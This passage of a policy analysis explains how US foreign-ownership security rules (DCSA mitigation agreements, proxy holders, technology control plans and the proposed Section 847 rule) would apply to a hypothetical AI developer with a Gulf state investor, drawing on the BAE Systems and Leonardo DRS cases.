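- Setting up a special executive committee for matters that affect classified work
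- Separating the part of the company that does classified work, physically or organisationally
- Adopting special board resolutions

These measures suit AI developers' dependencies in the Gulf. If a contract let a host government interrupt power to a data centre during a dispute, the developer could renegotiate that clause or show that it could move the affected work to another site. If one foreign government provided a large share of revenue, the developer could seek other customers, although that might take years.

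The requirement to show financial independence is also relevant to the soft power that Amodei described, which comes from the hope of future funding. Even if its agreements give Gulf funds no rights, a developer that has already planned its spending around their money has a weaker case for independence than one that can raise its next round from American investors.

Separation is the most practical option for a developer with a large consumer business. The developer could put its government work in a subsidiary with its own managers and premises, but DCSA would still look at the parent companies when assessing the subsidiary. If the subsidiary handles Top Secret information, the manual requires the parent that signed the FOCI agreement to be formally excluded from access to that information, unless the parent has its own need for access and qualifies.

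### Proscribed information under an SSA

An SSA leaves a foreign owner with real influence, so the rules add a further check before the company can see the most sensitive information. Proscribed information has five categories:

- Top Secret information
- Communications security material, which protects government communications
- Restricted Data, which concerns nuclear weapons and nuclear material
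- Special access programmes, which have tighter controls than their classification level normally requires
- Sensitive compartmented information, which concerns intelligence sources and methods

An AI developer that wants to work with intelligence agencies will probably need access to the last category. If it only wants Secret-level work for the armed forces, it may avoid this check.

Before a company under an SSA can see proscribed information, the government must make a national interest determination, which is a finding that the company's access is consistent with US national security interests. Under the current regulations, DCSA makes this determination after the contracting agency explains why the company needs access. The department's manual still describes an older arrangement in which the contracting agency makes the determination.

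DCSA can decide alone on Top Secret information and special access programmes. For the other categories, it needs the agreement of the agency that controls the information:

| Category | Agency that must concur |
|---|---|
| Sensitive compartmented information | Office of the Director of National Intelligence |
| Restricted Data | Department of Energy |
| Communications security material | National Security Agency |

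The controlling agency has 30 days to reply in writing. If it needs more information, it can ask for it in that reply instead of deciding, and then it only has to send an update every 30 days until it decides. Once an agency agrees, the company can start work with the category of information that agency controls while it waits for the other agencies.

A refusal blocks access only to the refusing agency's category. DCSA must then consider whether the reasons for the refusal also call for a stronger FOCI agreement or cast doubt on the company's clearance as a whole.

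An agency can approve access for one contract, for a programme or for all future work with the same category of information. The approval normally remains valid when a contract is renewed, but DCSA must reconsider the company's access if its FOCI changes materially. AI developers raise money far more often than most defence contractors, so they are more likely to trigger a reconsideration.

Contractors have long disliked this process. When the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) proposed changes to part 2004 in 2017, it received seven sets of comments from companies, industry groups and law firms. Most of the comments concerned national interest determinations, which commenters strongly recommended abolishing.

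Section 842 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019 removed the requirement for a national interest determination for certain companies under special security agreements (SSAs), starting in October 2020. The Federal Register (2020) notice that introduced part 117 added this exemption to the contractor rules. The exemption applies only to a US subsidiary whose ultimate parent and every intermediate parent are in the "national technology and industrial base", which part 117 defines as the industrial bases of the United States, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom.

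No Gulf state is on that list. A Gulf fund could not get the exemption by investing through a London holding company, because the ultimate parent would still be in the Gulf.

The U.S. Code's *Award of certain contracts to entities controlled by a foreign government* also bars the departments of Defense and Energy from awarding companies controlled by a foreign government national security contracts that require access to proscribed information. The Secretary of the department concerned can waive the ban after determining that a waiver is "essential to the national security interests of the United States". This standard is stricter than the one for a national interest determination, which requires only that access be consistent with those interests.

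DFARS's *Disclosure of Ownership or Control by a Foreign Government* (2022), part of the department's procurement rules, defines control here as the power, "whether exercised or exercisable", to control the appointment or tenure of the company's officers or of a majority of its directors. The definition sets no ownership percentage, so a fund with a small stake could meet it if its investment agreement let it dismiss the senior officers. A fund with a large non-voting stake might not meet it.

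An SSA does not lift this ban, so a state-controlled company would need both the national interest determination and the waiver. Under a proxy agreement or voting trust, it would need neither, because these arrangements effectively remove the foreign government's control.

### Deadlines, exceptions and failed talks

When DCSA concludes that a company must address FOCI, it notifies the company, which then has 30 days to submit a plan. If the company misses the deadline, DCSA stops processing its clearance application or, if the company already has a clearance, begins to revoke it. DCSA must respond to the plan in writing within another 30 days and can propose changes.

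The contracting agencies normally have 30 days to object to the plan as well. An objection counts only if a senior official signs it, which makes it harder for a lower-level office to block an agreement. If nobody objects, DCSA can go ahead.

A company can appeal DCSA's finding of FOCI, or the measures DCSA wants, to the agency's director within 30 days of the decision. Under the manual, the director's ruling is the final agency decision.

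The manual divides limited eligibility, the narrow exception for companies without a FOCI agreement, into four types. An AI developer would most likely use the type for a compelling need, since the others are for joint weapons programmes, foreign governments' own contracts and freight forwarders. A senior official of the contracting agency must explain the need and accept in writing the risk of leaving the FOCI in place. The limits on access then apply to all the company's employees, including US citizens.

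Limited eligibility would normally require an industrial security agreement between the United States and the investor's home country, although part 117 allows an exception in extraordinary circumstances. It would be of little use to a state-controlled developer that wanted intelligence contracts, because it would not give the developer access to proscribed information.

If talks fail, a company without a clearance does not get one, and an existing contractor loses its clearance in the stages described earlier. If a foreign takeover or merger closes before DCSA has accepted a plan, the agency invalidates the company's clearance until an acceptable plan and interim protections are in place. If CFIUS is reviewing the same deal, DCSA can also recommend a full investigation. A developer therefore does better to agree terms with DCSA before the deal closes.

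### One developer, four investments

Calder AI is a hypothetical American developer with nine directors. It wants a Top Secret clearance so its engineers can adapt its models for an intelligence agency, which involves working with sensitive compartmented information. Its only significant foreign investor is a Gulf state fund, and Americans own the rest. CFIUS would apply different tests to the same four investments.

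**Case A: The fund holds 3 percent in non-voting shares and has no other rights.** DCSA would probably require no measure, or at most an ordinary board resolution. The stake is below the 5 percent threshold for reporting ownership, but Calder would still have to disclose the investment agreement as a contract with a foreign person. DCSA would review the agreement and find that it gives the fund no power to direct or decide anything.

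DCSA's discretion here mostly concerns ties outside the shareholding. If the fund's government also hosted Calder's largest data centre, or a related company had lent Calder money, the agency could ask for a special board resolution or changes to the contracts involved. It would also check whether the fund could convert its shares into voting shares.

**Case B: the fund holds 12 percent of the votes but has no board seat.** DCSA would probably accept a board resolution, as in its example of the British national with 10 percent. But that example involves a private individual from a close ally, while Calder's investor belongs to a government, so DCSA could reasonably insist on the special version.

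The answer also depends on how Calder elects its directors. Under ordinary voting, a 12 percent shareholder cannot elect anyone if the other shareholders vote against it. Some companies use cumulative voting, which lets a shareholder put all its votes behind one candidate. With 100 shares and nine seats to fill, the fund's 12 shares would give it 108 votes. The other 88 shares would have 792 votes, enough to give nine rival candidates only 88 each. The fund could therefore guarantee itself a seat, and a board resolution would no longer be appropriate.

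The fund might also ask for an observer, who attends board meetings without a vote. The regulations do not specify whether an observer counts as board representation. DCSA could accept one under a resolution that excludes the observer from classified matters, or it could ask for an SCA because the observer would hear most of what a director hears.

**In Case C, the fund holds 12 percent of the votes and appoints one of the nine directors.** Calder would need an SCA because the fund now has a right to board representation but Americans still control the company. Calder would have to appoint at least one outside director and set up the security committee, though the fund's director could still take part in ordinary business. Calder could continue its intelligence work without a national interest determination, because an SCA places no special limit on access.

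DCSA could ask for more outside directors. It could also decide that the fund has effective control despite its small stake, for example if the investment agreement let the fund veto the budget and the choice of chief executive. Calder would then need at least an SSA, and its access to intelligence material would be in doubt. If the fund is willing to give up its right to a board seat, a simple alternative is to return to the board resolution of case B. A fund that wants only a financial return may not mind giving up the seat.

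**In Case D, the fund holds 60 percent of the votes and can elect most of the board.** Calder would probably need a proxy agreement for the intelligence work it wants. The fund would keep its shares, its financial return and its vetoes over major transactions, but three Americans with clearances would cast its votes.

An SSA would be possible in theory, but Calder would need a national interest determination, the agreement of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and a waiver of the ban on state-controlled contractors. An agency might support these requests if it badly needed Calder's models and no other developer could supply comparable ones. That case would be hard to make now that several American developers compete for such contracts. If Calder wanted only Secret-level work, however, an SSA would be the natural choice, and the fund could keep a minority of the board seats.

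DCSA would have the most discretion in this case. It could refuse even a proxy agreement if it thought Calder could not survive without the fund's money. It would also have to decide whether a 60 percent stake gave the fund control. If Calder had a special class of shares that let an American trust elect most of its directors, as Anthropic does, the fund could hold a majority of the ordinary votes without being able to choose most of the board. An SCA might then be enough, if the fund had no other way to control the company's officers.

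## Running a company under a FOCI agreement

The FOCI agreements stronger than a board resolution are the SCA, the SSA, the proxy agreement and the voting trust. A company under any of them must take on independent directors, set up a permanent security committee and write plans that govern who can use its networks, enter its buildings and do business with its foreign owner.

The defence contractor BAE Systems Inc., the American subsidiary of a British company, operates under an SSA. Leonardo DRS, an American defence electronics company majority-owned by Italy's Leonardo, operates under a proxy agreement whose terms it has published. The AI examples below apply the rules to likely situations at Calder AI, the hypothetical developer from the previous section.

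### Outside directors and proxy holders

Outside directors and proxy holders must pass nearly the same tests of independence, but they have different jobs. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a proxy holder must be able to insulate the foreign owner from the whole company, while an outside director only has to separate the owner from the classified work. Calder's proxy holders would vote the owner's shares on everything from electing directors to changing the bylaws. An outside director would have one vote on the board and could not vote the owner's shares.

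*Frequently Asked Questions Regarding FOCI*, 2009 guidance from DCSA's predecessor, the Defense Security Service, extended the ban on previous involvement with the company or its owner to the candidate's immediate family and to any earlier contractual, financial or employment relationship. Under that definition, Calder could not appoint a retired general whose daughter works in its sales team.

DCSA can also consider how many other boards a candidate sits on, although some people hold several FOCI board posts. Kenneth Krieg, a former head of Pentagon acquisitions and a proxy holder at Leonardo DRS, serves on several private and FOCI boards, according to the company's *Proxy Statement* (2026). In 2009 the agency kept no list of suitable candidates and left companies to find their own.

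The proxy holders at Leonardo DRS are there to keep its foreign owner, Leonardo, at a distance, but Leonardo's American holding company picks them after consulting Leonardo. A new appointment takes effect only when DCSA approves it. The arrangement depends on that veto and on how little Leonardo can do to a proxy holder afterwards.

Leonardo DRS's *Form 8-K* (2025), a stock-market filing, includes the agreement as an attachment. The owner can dismiss a proxy holder for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, but must tell DCSA at least 20 days before it files the dismissal. It can also petition DCSA for a dismissal over a breach of the agreement, which includes an inability to protect the owner's legitimate economic interests. DCSA decides these petitions at its sole discretion. The company can raise proxy holders' pay during their tenure but cannot cut it.

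Brower and Capito (2025) write in *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era* that outside directors under an SSA are also hard to remove. The parent usually has to notify the government first, and a director who objects may then complain that the parent is seeking improper control and endangering national security. Few parents want that argument with DCSA, even if they are right. Brower and Capito are lawyers who advise companies on these matters, so they pay close attention to the owner's difficulties, but Brower has also worked at DCSA's predecessor.

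Directors of an American company normally owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, but the Leonardo DRS agreement requires proxy holders to put the US national interest first. They must serve the interests of the company and its shareholder where these do not conflict with the national interest, and must take the care that an ordinarily prudent person would. The 2009 guidance used milder wording, under which directors acted in the company's best interests, consistent with national security concerns.

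"National interest" has a fairly narrow meaning here. An earlier version of the contract, Leonardo DRS's *Amended and Restated Proxy Agreement*, defines it as the country's essential security interests in relation to the competing interests of foreign governments. Its two examples are control over classified and export-controlled information, and reliable performance of classified contracts.

If Calder's managers wanted to delay a model because it might help criminals write malware, that definition would not clearly oblige proxy holders to support them. It would apply more directly to a decision to withdraw a model from an intelligence agency mid-contract, because reliable performance is one of the interests proxy holders must protect. The examples are not exhaustive, so a proxy holder could argue for a wider reading.

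Brower and Capito write that friction can also arise when directors assume that whatever is good for the American company is good for national security, and so resist closing a production line or cutting staff. They advise owners to remind directors that a painful decision for the company can serve the shareholders without harming security.

### The Government Security Committee

The independent directors do most of their security work through the Government Security Committee, a permanent committee of the board. Unless DCSA approves something else, its members are the outside directors or proxy holders and any company officers on the board who hold clearances. An owner's representative on the board does not sit on the committee. The committee must make sure the company has procedures to protect classified information, investigates violations promptly and reports them. Under the Department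 of Defense manual, the committee is also responsible for compliance with export controls and must appoint a technology control officer.

The facility security officer, who runs the company's security programme, works under the committee's authority and attends its meetings as its principal adviser. Management selects the officer, but the committee's chairman must agree to the appointment and to any replacement. If Calder's security officer refused to let a popular research director into the classified cluster, the chief executive could not bring in someone more accommodating without the chairman's agreement.

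Leonardo DRS has a larger committee than the rules require. It includes all five proxy holders, the chief executive, the general counsel, the facility security officer and the technology control officer. The committee met four times in 2025, while the full board met seven times. Besides protecting information, it oversees staff training on the agreement and on reporting suspicious contacts.

DCSA meets the committee at least once a year. They go over any breaches, any practical problems with the agreement and whether the company's controls need adjusting. The chairman also sends DCSA an annual report, which must cover:

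- How the company is carrying out the agreement
- Changes to security procedures, and the reasons for them
- Every act of noncompliance, deliberate or accidental, and what the company did about it
- Changes among senior managers and key board members
- Changes in ownership or structure, including any that are still pending
- Anything else that could affect how well the agreement works

Calder would have to report each of its frequent funding rounds here, along with any acquisition or reorganisation.

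The company must send this report to DCSA, which keeps it for 15 years, but the rules do not require anyone to publish it. Shareholders and the public may therefore never learn of a breach, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how often the agreements fail.

If Leonardo DRS seriously breaches its FOCI agreement, the Department of Defense can transfer its classified contracts to a company that is not under FOCI, at DRS's expense, or cancel them and refuse to award new ones. The department can also revoke DRS's clearance. The harshest penalty is to bar DRS from all government contracts, including unclassified ones.

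### The technology control plan

DCSA puts the detailed rules in supplements to the agreement, so the company can change them without renegotiating all of it. In 2009, a company had 45 days after its agreement took effect to submit drafts of its technology and communications plans. Now DCSA must approve the required supplements before it considers the agreement final, which gives the company a reason to start writing them early.

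The technology control plan mainly describes how the company will stop employees and visitors who are not US citizens from accessing information without authorisation. The usual methods include special badges, escorts, separate work areas and security briefings. Foreign staff can see controlled information only if the government has authorised that specific disclosure, for example with an export licence.

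If Calder's engineers trained a model on classified documents, someone might be able to recover parts of those documents from the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. The government would therefore probably treat the weights as classified. Calder would have to keep them on a separate cluster that only cleared staff could use, and control the training logs and test results in the same way.

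Non-citizen researchers could keep working on Calder's commercial models, as long as export rules did not restrict those models too. The regulation refers to citizenship, so the plan would apply to a permanent resident who had worked at Calder for ten years as well as to a new arrival.

This would cause trouble if, for example, a training run failed on the classified cluster and the person best able to fix it was Canadian. Calder would have to reproduce the fault with unclassified data or manage without that person. A developer that recruits heavily abroad would need to build a second team of citizens with clearances, and would have to compete with every other contractor for them.

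### The electronic communications plan

The electronic communications plan separates the company's networks from those of the foreign owner and its affiliates. It must include a diagram showing which networks they share and which the owner cannot reach. It also covers firewalls, remote administration, monitoring, maintenance and, where appropriate, separate email servers. The Department of Defense manual requires this plan under an SSA, a proxy agreement or a voting trust, but does not list it among the requirements for an SCA.

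Cloud accounts would probably need the most attention at an AI developer. If Calder and a company owned by its Gulf investor had tested models in a shared cloud account, an administrator on the investor's side might still be able to copy files or create new users. Calder would need to move its work to an account only it controlled and cancel the old passwords and access keys. It would also have to check any data centre where the investor's staff could maintain the machines remotely.

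The plan is meant to limit influence as well as leaks. Leonardo DRS's earlier agreement counts telephone calls and video conferences as electronic communications, and makes the security committee responsible for ensuring that the owner does not use them to interfere with classified contracts. Proxy holders must immediately report to DCSA any message from the owner that they think is an attempt at forbidden control. A fund manager's casual call to Calder's chief executive about the company's military work could therefore be reported to the government.

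### The affiliated operations plan

An owner and its subsidiary often share accountants, software and staff, and sell things to each other. The affiliated operations plan sets out which of these dealings the company may continue and how it will control them. It is meant to keep ordinary business arrangements from giving the owner back the influence that the agreement took away.

Under Leonardo DRS's earlier agreement, the plan covers employees who work for both the company and its owner, outside professionals such as lawyers or IT consultants who serve both, and other products and services that could give the owner operational leverage over the company. A majority of the proxy holders must consent to joint research and other commercial partnerships. If the company uses the owner's technology in a classified contract, it must normally notify the agency that placed the contract.

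Computing power would probably be the biggest item for Calder. If a company in the investor's group supplied a third of Calder's chips, it could pressure Calder by threatening to cut off the supply, whatever price Calder paid. Calder would also have to disclose a joint research project with the investor's other companies or a deal to supply them with models.

It is less clear what would happen if Calder and its investor both rented servers from the same large American cloud company. The DRS agreement covers information technology as a professional service, but it was plainly written with consultants and advisers in mind. Calder could point to its separate contract and account, since the agreement treats separate engagement letters and projects as reducing the risk.

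Brower and Capito warn companies against accepting the government's standard plan just to finish quickly. That plan forbids most dealings between affiliates or requires advance approval for them, so the company will probably have to ask for relief later. They recommend starting with a list of the services the company needs and negotiating a plan that allows them. This would be difficult for a developer whose need for computing power changes every few months.

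### The facilities location plan

A cleared company generally cannot share an address or location with its foreign parent or an affiliate. If their premises are close together, the company must prepare a facilities location plan, and DCSA can approve the sites if it is satisfied that their closeness will not weaken the company's security. Leonardo DRS, for example, may have to provide maps and floor plans that show where employees sit.

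The rule seems to have been designed for offices and factories, but it would also affect joint data centres. Calder would be unlikely to put classified work in a building that its investor's group operated in the Gulf. Under terms like those at Leonardo DRS, it would still need DCSA's approval even if the site ran only its consumer chatbot, because the restriction applies to the company's facilities in general.

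Much would depend on whether the data centre operator counted as the investor's affiliate. Under the regulation, two companies are affiliates if one controls the other or the same ultimate parent controls both. Companies from the same country are not affiliates merely because they often work together. If the same government controlled both the fund and the data centre operator, Calder would struggle to argue that they were unrelated.

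### BAE Systems Inc.

BAE Systems Inc. runs a very large defence business under an SSA. It had sales of $18.6 billion in 2025, employs nearly 41,500 people and is among the ten largest prime contractors to the Department of Defense. The SSA is a contract between the company, its British parent BAE Systems plc and the US government. BAE Systems said in a 2024 announcement that the agreement allows it to supply the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies.

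BAE Systems' *Outside Directors* lists the ten members of the American company's board in 2026:

| Role | Number | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Outside directors | 5 | Former heads of the US Navy, the CIA and the National Reconnaissance Office, and former deputy heads of the Army and Air Force |
| Officer directors | 3 | The chief executive, the general counsel and the head of government relations |
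| Inside directors | 2 | The parent's chief executive and its finance director |

The outside directors outnumber the parent's two representatives, as an SSA requires, but they hold half the seats, so they need the support of at least one company officer to win a vote. One of the outside directors, Admiral Jonathan Greenert, chairs the board and has served on it since April 2016.

Tom Arseneault, the chief executive of the American company, also sits on the British parent's board, although he is not an inside director. The 2009 guidance allowed no overlap under an SSA apart from the inside directors, so either the policy has changed since then or BAE obtained different terms.

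The agreement also restricts the parent. BAE Systems' *Matters Reserved for the Board* (2026) gives the British board authority over the group's structure, but allows it to change the American business only in accordance with the SSA. The American company's chief security officer is responsible for carrying out the agreement and for industrial, international and physical security, according to a BAE Systems (2024) biography.

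BAE's outside directors have held top posts in the military and the intelligence agencies, but none built a career in AI research. Brower and Capito advise space companies to find directors who understand expensive research and long product tests. An AI developer would need such directors too, because its board has to judge whether to spend billions of dollars on a training run before anyone knows how good the model will be. The independence rules would make them hard to find.

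### Leonardo DRS and its new agreement

Leonardo owns 71.3 percent of Leonardo DRS, and the Italian state holds about 30 percent of Leonardo. DRS has nine directors. Five are proxy holders, compared with the usual three. The other four are the chief executive and three directors whom the proxy holders selected from candidates the owner proposed. Frances Townsend, a proxy holder and former White House homeland security adviser, became chair in January 2026. Her predecessor, William Lynn, had been both chairman and chief executive.

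DRS operated under an interim proxy agreement for four years while it waited for the Department of Defense to approve a final one. The company, its owners and the department had agreed to this in a commitment letter signed in February 2021, and the final agreement took effect on 1 March 2025. DRS kept its clearance throughout, so the delay did not stop its classified work, but its owners and the proxy holders had to run the company on terms that DCSA might still change.

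The new agreement gives the owner and the company somewhat more freedom:

- The owner can reappoint a proxy holder without DCSA's approval, provided there has been no break in service.
- The company and its owner can agree to enlarge the board, as long as proxy holders have at least as many seats as the other directors. They could therefore lose their present majority and be left with half.
- The committee that nominates directors needs only a majority of proxy holders. The earlier text reserved it for proxy holders alone after a stock-market listing.

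Reappointment matters because proxy holders can serve for a long time. Townsend and Krieg have been on the board since 2009. They had no ties to the company when they joined, but their independence is harder to assess after 17 years. Four of the five proxy holders also own between 20,000 and 31,000 DRS shares each. Owning shares is normal for directors of a listed company and gives them a reason to protect all shareholders, but it also gives them a personal stake in decisions where profit and security conflict.

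Leonardo has kept important financial rights. Under a separate agreement of June 2025, its holding company must consent before DRS creates a new class or series of stock, lists or delists its shares, changes its auditor or makes material changes to its accounting policies. These rights probably cause little trouble at an established defence contractor, but at a private AI developer they could let the owner block the next funding round, since each round usually creates a new series of shares. An owner with no say over Calder's research could still slow that research by refusing consent.

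DRS does little business with the rest of the Leonardo group. In 2025 it sold the group $29 million of goods and services and bought $7 million. Judging by its reported bookings, those sales were less than 1 percent of its revenue. An AI developer that relied on its investor for data centres would find it much harder to keep the two businesses apart.

### Putting the classified work in a subsidiary

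DRS has about 7,300 employees and just over 1,750 security clearances, so most people at the company governed by the agreement have no clearance. At a developer with a large consumer business, the share with clearances would probably be much smaller. Brower and Capito suggest that foreign-owned companies consider moving their classified business into a subsidiary below the commercial one. The FOCI agreement could then cover only the subsidiary, leaving the rest of the group freer to work with its investors.

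The rule that formally excludes the parent from a subsidiary's Top Secret information also applies to any intermediate parents, but their outside directors can sometimes get access. If a parent with a Secret clearance has an SSA and its subsidiary has a Top Secret clearance, the subsidiary can sponsor the parent's outside directors for the access they need to oversee the subsidiary.

A company can also do this the other way round. Leonardo DRS's agreement normally binds all its subsidiaries, but the security committee can exclude some from its terms. An AI developer could in principle put a cleared company at the top and leave a commercial subsidiary outside the agreement, though this would be awkward for a business that earns most of its money from the public.

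Brower and Capito add that a separate subsidiary may work only if it can largely support itself financially and operationally. This is a serious obstacle for an AI developer. If Calder set up a subsidiary called Calder Federal, the subsidiary could not afford to train a leading model, so it would have to get new models from its parent every few months. Each transfer would probably count as a service between affiliates that had to be included in the affiliated operations plan.

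Information would flow mostly in one direction. Calder could send its commercial weights to the subsidiary, where cleared engineers would adapt them to the agency's needs. If the adapted weights, the agency's prompts and the failure records were classified, they would have to stay at the subsidiary. Calder could not then use them to improve its next commercial model, and its safety researchers might not learn about a dangerous failure unless someone could describe it in unclassified terms.

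Calder's own leaders would be in the same position. If the details of the work were Top Secret and Calder was an excluded parent, its chief executive could not check whether the agency was using the model in ways the company's policies forbid. Only the subsidiary's cleared managers and directors could see any violation and object to it.

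## Extending FOCI checks to unclassified defence contracts

The FOCI agreements described so far apply only to companies that need access to classified information. An AI developer can do a lot of unclassified work for the Department of Defense, some of it sensitive, without a clearance. Section 847 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2020 required the department to examine who owns its larger contractors, including those without clearances.

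The department has been slow to carry out the law. Congress gave it until 1 July 2021 to change its procurement rules, according to SmallGovCon's *Proposed Updates to DFARS Regarding Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence*. The department adopted an internal policy, Instruction 5205.87, in May 2024 but did not propose the rule change until 7 May 2026. DCSA expected a final version by 1 October, according to ISI's *FOCI Expansion Rule*, but the department had apparently not issued one by early December 2026. The requirements below therefore probably do not bind contractors yet, and they may change in the final version.

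In its Federal Register notice (2026), the department argues that foreign adversaries have used their influence over unclassified contractors to get sensitive information, intellectual property and critical technologies. The notice gives no examples, but the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that supports the rule, gives one in its public comment, *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2026). In 2018 the Air Force had to cancel a $420 million contract for bomb components because of the manufacturer's ties to a sanctioned Russian oligarch. The new rule would move this kind of check ahead of the contract award.

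### What the proposed rule would require

The rule would apply to companies that hold or seek a Department of Defense contract worth more than $5 million. It would also apply to subcontractors at every level whose own subcontracts exceed that amount. Together, the rule and the department's instruction set out these steps:

1. The company submits Standard Form 328, the disclosure form for foreign ties, and contact details for each foreign beneficial owner. By making an offer for the contract, it also confirms that this information is current, accurate and complete.
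2. DCSA reviews the company and reports to the office that wants to buy from it. The instruction, the Department of Defense's *Mitigating Risks Related to Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence* (2024), allows 25 working days for this.
3. The buying office decides whether the foreign ties create a risk and whether protective measures could deal with it. If they could, the company must agree to the measures when it receives the contract and put them in place within 90 calendar days. If they could not, the department may not award the contract.
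4. Before signing, the contracting officer checks that DCSA's online system lists the company as eligible. The officer must check again before modifying or extending the contract.

A beneficial owner is anyone who directly or indirectly has or shares the power to vote or sell a company's shares, such as a Gulf fund that invests through holding companies.

DCSA has less authority over unclassified contracts than over clearances. In *National Defense Authorization Act, Section 847*, its page about the law, DCSA explains that it will supply information about risk and leave the contract decision to the buying office. An office that urgently wants a particular model could therefore accept a foreign tie that worries DCSA.

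The test for FOCI also changes when a company has no clearance. Officials ask whether a foreign interest has the power to direct the company in a way that could endanger national security or expose "sensitive data, systems, or processes", rather than asking about classified information. A company also meets the test if a foreign interest could influence its business in a way that harms its work on the contract. If a developer ran a military service's software from a data centre in the Gulf, the host government's power to cut off the electricity could be enough.

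### Updates and the 90-day limit

A contractor would have to update its form whenever its foreign ownership or influence changed. If the contractor thought a change might put it or a subcontractor under FOCI, it would have three business days to report the new owner's name and other relevant information. If DCSA then told the contractor the change posed a risk, it would have ten business days to start a plan and confirm that it would follow DCSA's recommendations.

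A developer that took money from a Gulf fund halfway through a contract might have to renegotiate the fund's rights within 90 days of DCSA identifying a risk. It would do better if the investment agreement already required the fund to accept any changes the government demanded.

Ninety days is very little time for the more restrictive FOCI agreements. Leonardo DRS spent four years under an interim proxy agreement before it got a final one. The Department of Defense instruction sets the limit at 90 calendar days in one passage and 90 working days, which is more than four months, in another. The proposed rule uses calendar days.

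The notice doesn't list the measures a company without a clearance might have to accept. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) notes they might include restrictions on how a foreign-owned company is governed, as in classified work. Another law firm, Pillsbury, thinks the department could adapt any existing agreement, from board resolutions to proxy agreements. It expects wide use of technology control plans, because some government offices already impose FOCI measures on unclassified work. Pillsbury had earlier predicted that the requirements would be milder than those for companies with clearances.

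### How many companies it would affect

The department estimates that the rule could affect 37,740 companies, 57 percent of them small businesses. From 2022 to 2024, an average of 3,774 companies a year won awards above $5 million that were not purely commercial. The department multiplied that number by two, assuming two bidders for each award, and then by five, assuming five subcontractors for each winner.

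The multiplication is hard to justify. It counts five subcontractors for each losing bidder and leaves out the bidders themselves. Counting two bidders per award, and subcontractors only for the winners, gives about 26,400 companies. The department also assumed that no purely commercial contract would come under the rule, because it could not predict how often officials would override the exemption for such contracts.

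DCSA handles about 2,000 FOCI cases a year. People often compare the estimate with this figure, but the agency oversees far more companies than that. Squire Patton Boggs' *Recent DCSA Updates Regarding Expansion of FOCI Requirements to Unclassified Government Contracts* gives a better comparison, based on DCSA's forecast that the caseload would rise from about 2,000 to about 41,000 a year. That is an increase from roughly eight cases per working day to more than 160.

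### The exclusion for commercial products and services

Under Section 847, the rule would apply to a contract for commercial products or services only if a "designated senior DoD official" found that the contract involved a risk or potential risk to national security, or a potential compromise because of sensitive data, systems or processes.

The department had not chosen this official when it published the proposal. Its 2024 instruction gave the decision to the heads of its components, including the military departments and defence agencies, and to officials they designate. If the final rule keeps that arrangement, the Army and the Navy could reach different conclusions about the same AI product.

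The proposed rule doesn't define "sensitive data, systems, or processes" either. The instruction's examples are personally identifiable information, cybersecurity and national security systems. These could cover much of what the department might do with a language model, if read broadly. Even an assistant that only drafts emails will soon receive personal information about its users.

Before any official can use this power, the department must separately determine in writing that exempting commercial purchases would not be in its best interest. Without that determination, an older law exempts those purchases from new procurement requirements. The department plans to make it, reasoning in the Federal Register notice that FOCI risk depends on who owns a company and not necessarily on what the company sells.

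This reasoning is persuasive when applied to AI developers. If a foreign investor could influence how a developer trained its main model, the department would have the same problem whether it bought the standard version or a customised one. But this is also a reason not to exempt commercial purchases, so FDD wants the rule to cover commercial contracts, including those for off-the-shelf products.

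The exclusion may also become more important. An April 2025 executive order requires contracting officers to explain why a commercial product won't meet their needs before they buy anything else. The more the department follows that order, the more of its purchases will fall outside the ownership checks unless officials intervene.

### Five contracts for one developer

Calder AI, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, again has a Gulf state fund among its investors. This time it has no clearance and wants only unclassified work. The proposed rule would probably treat its contracts as follows:

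| Contract | Likely position | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million for staff to use Calder's standard model at its usual prices | Outside the rule | An official finds that the contract involves a security risk |
| $20 million to use the same model on service members' medical records | Outside at first | An override is more likely because the records contain personal information |
| $20 million to fine-tune the model on Army repair manuals | Unclear | Whether businesses commonly buy similar fine-tuning |
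| $20 million to build a system for planning ammunition deliveries | Inside the rule | The value falls to $5 million or less |
| $8 million to supply standard model access to another company's custom defence project | Unclear | Whether the final clause exempts commercial subcontracts |

The third contract is difficult because government procurement rules can treat a modified product as commercial if the modification is minor or of a kind that ordinary customers can usually buy. Many businesses pay developers to adapt models to their own documents, so Calder could argue that the Army was buying the same service. That argument would be weaker if Calder had to train a new model or build functions that only an army would need.

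In the fifth case, the rule's general policy exempts commercial products and services. But under the clause, the main contractor must pass the requirements on in all subcontracts above $5 million, with no exception for commercial ones. A cautious contractor might insist that Calder obtain eligible status anyway.

Calder could also try to keep its custom work small. If it sold $20 million of standard access under one contract and $4 million of custom work under another, neither contract would trigger the rule without an override. The Council of Defense and Space Industry Associations, which represents eight industry groups, has asked the department to confirm that the threshold applies to each contract separately. If the department agrees, this arrangement will be easier to defend.

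The department also funds AI work through research grants and cooperative agreements. The instruction covers research awards above $5 million, but the proposed clause is part of the procurement rules and would not automatically appear in grants or cooperative agreements. The department would have to add the requirement through its separate regulations for those awards.

### Objections to the proposal

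The department received 36 public comments by the deadline of 6 July 2026. The main industry response came from the Council of Defense and Space Industry Associations (CODSIA, 2026), which supports the rule's aim but asks for changes to almost every part of how it would work. CODSIA's members include associations for software and technology companies, many of which sell commercial products to the department.

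The most practical complaint about the proposal is delay. A contracting officer could not extend even a successful contract until DCSA's system showed the company as eligible, so a backlog at the agency could interrupt work that nobody considered risky. The law firm Butzel expects long waits to be a particular problem for companies with venture capital, private equity or foreign limited partners (*Analyzing DoD’s Proposal to Require Extensive FOCI Disclosures and Mitigation Measures*, 2026), and AI start-ups often have all three.

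CODSIA wants the department to let contracts go ahead if the company has submitted everything on time and DCSA has found no risk that cannot be mitigated. This would protect companies from delays at the agency, but it would also let a company with a serious foreign tie start work before anyone had examined that tie. A better compromise might be to allow extensions of existing contracts during a delay and keep the full check for new ones.

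Some evidence supports the worry about DCSA's capacity. In all 12 focus groups held for GAO's April 2026 audit, participants reported too few staff at a DCSA centre set up to reduce the workload of regional officials. CODSIA also cites the audit's findings that the agency's online system was slow and often unavailable. DCSA says that it has "the necessary resources" and has been hiring for the new work, but it has never handled close to 41,000 cases a year. CODSIA's proposed pilot would test whether DCSA has enough resources before contracts depend on its checks.

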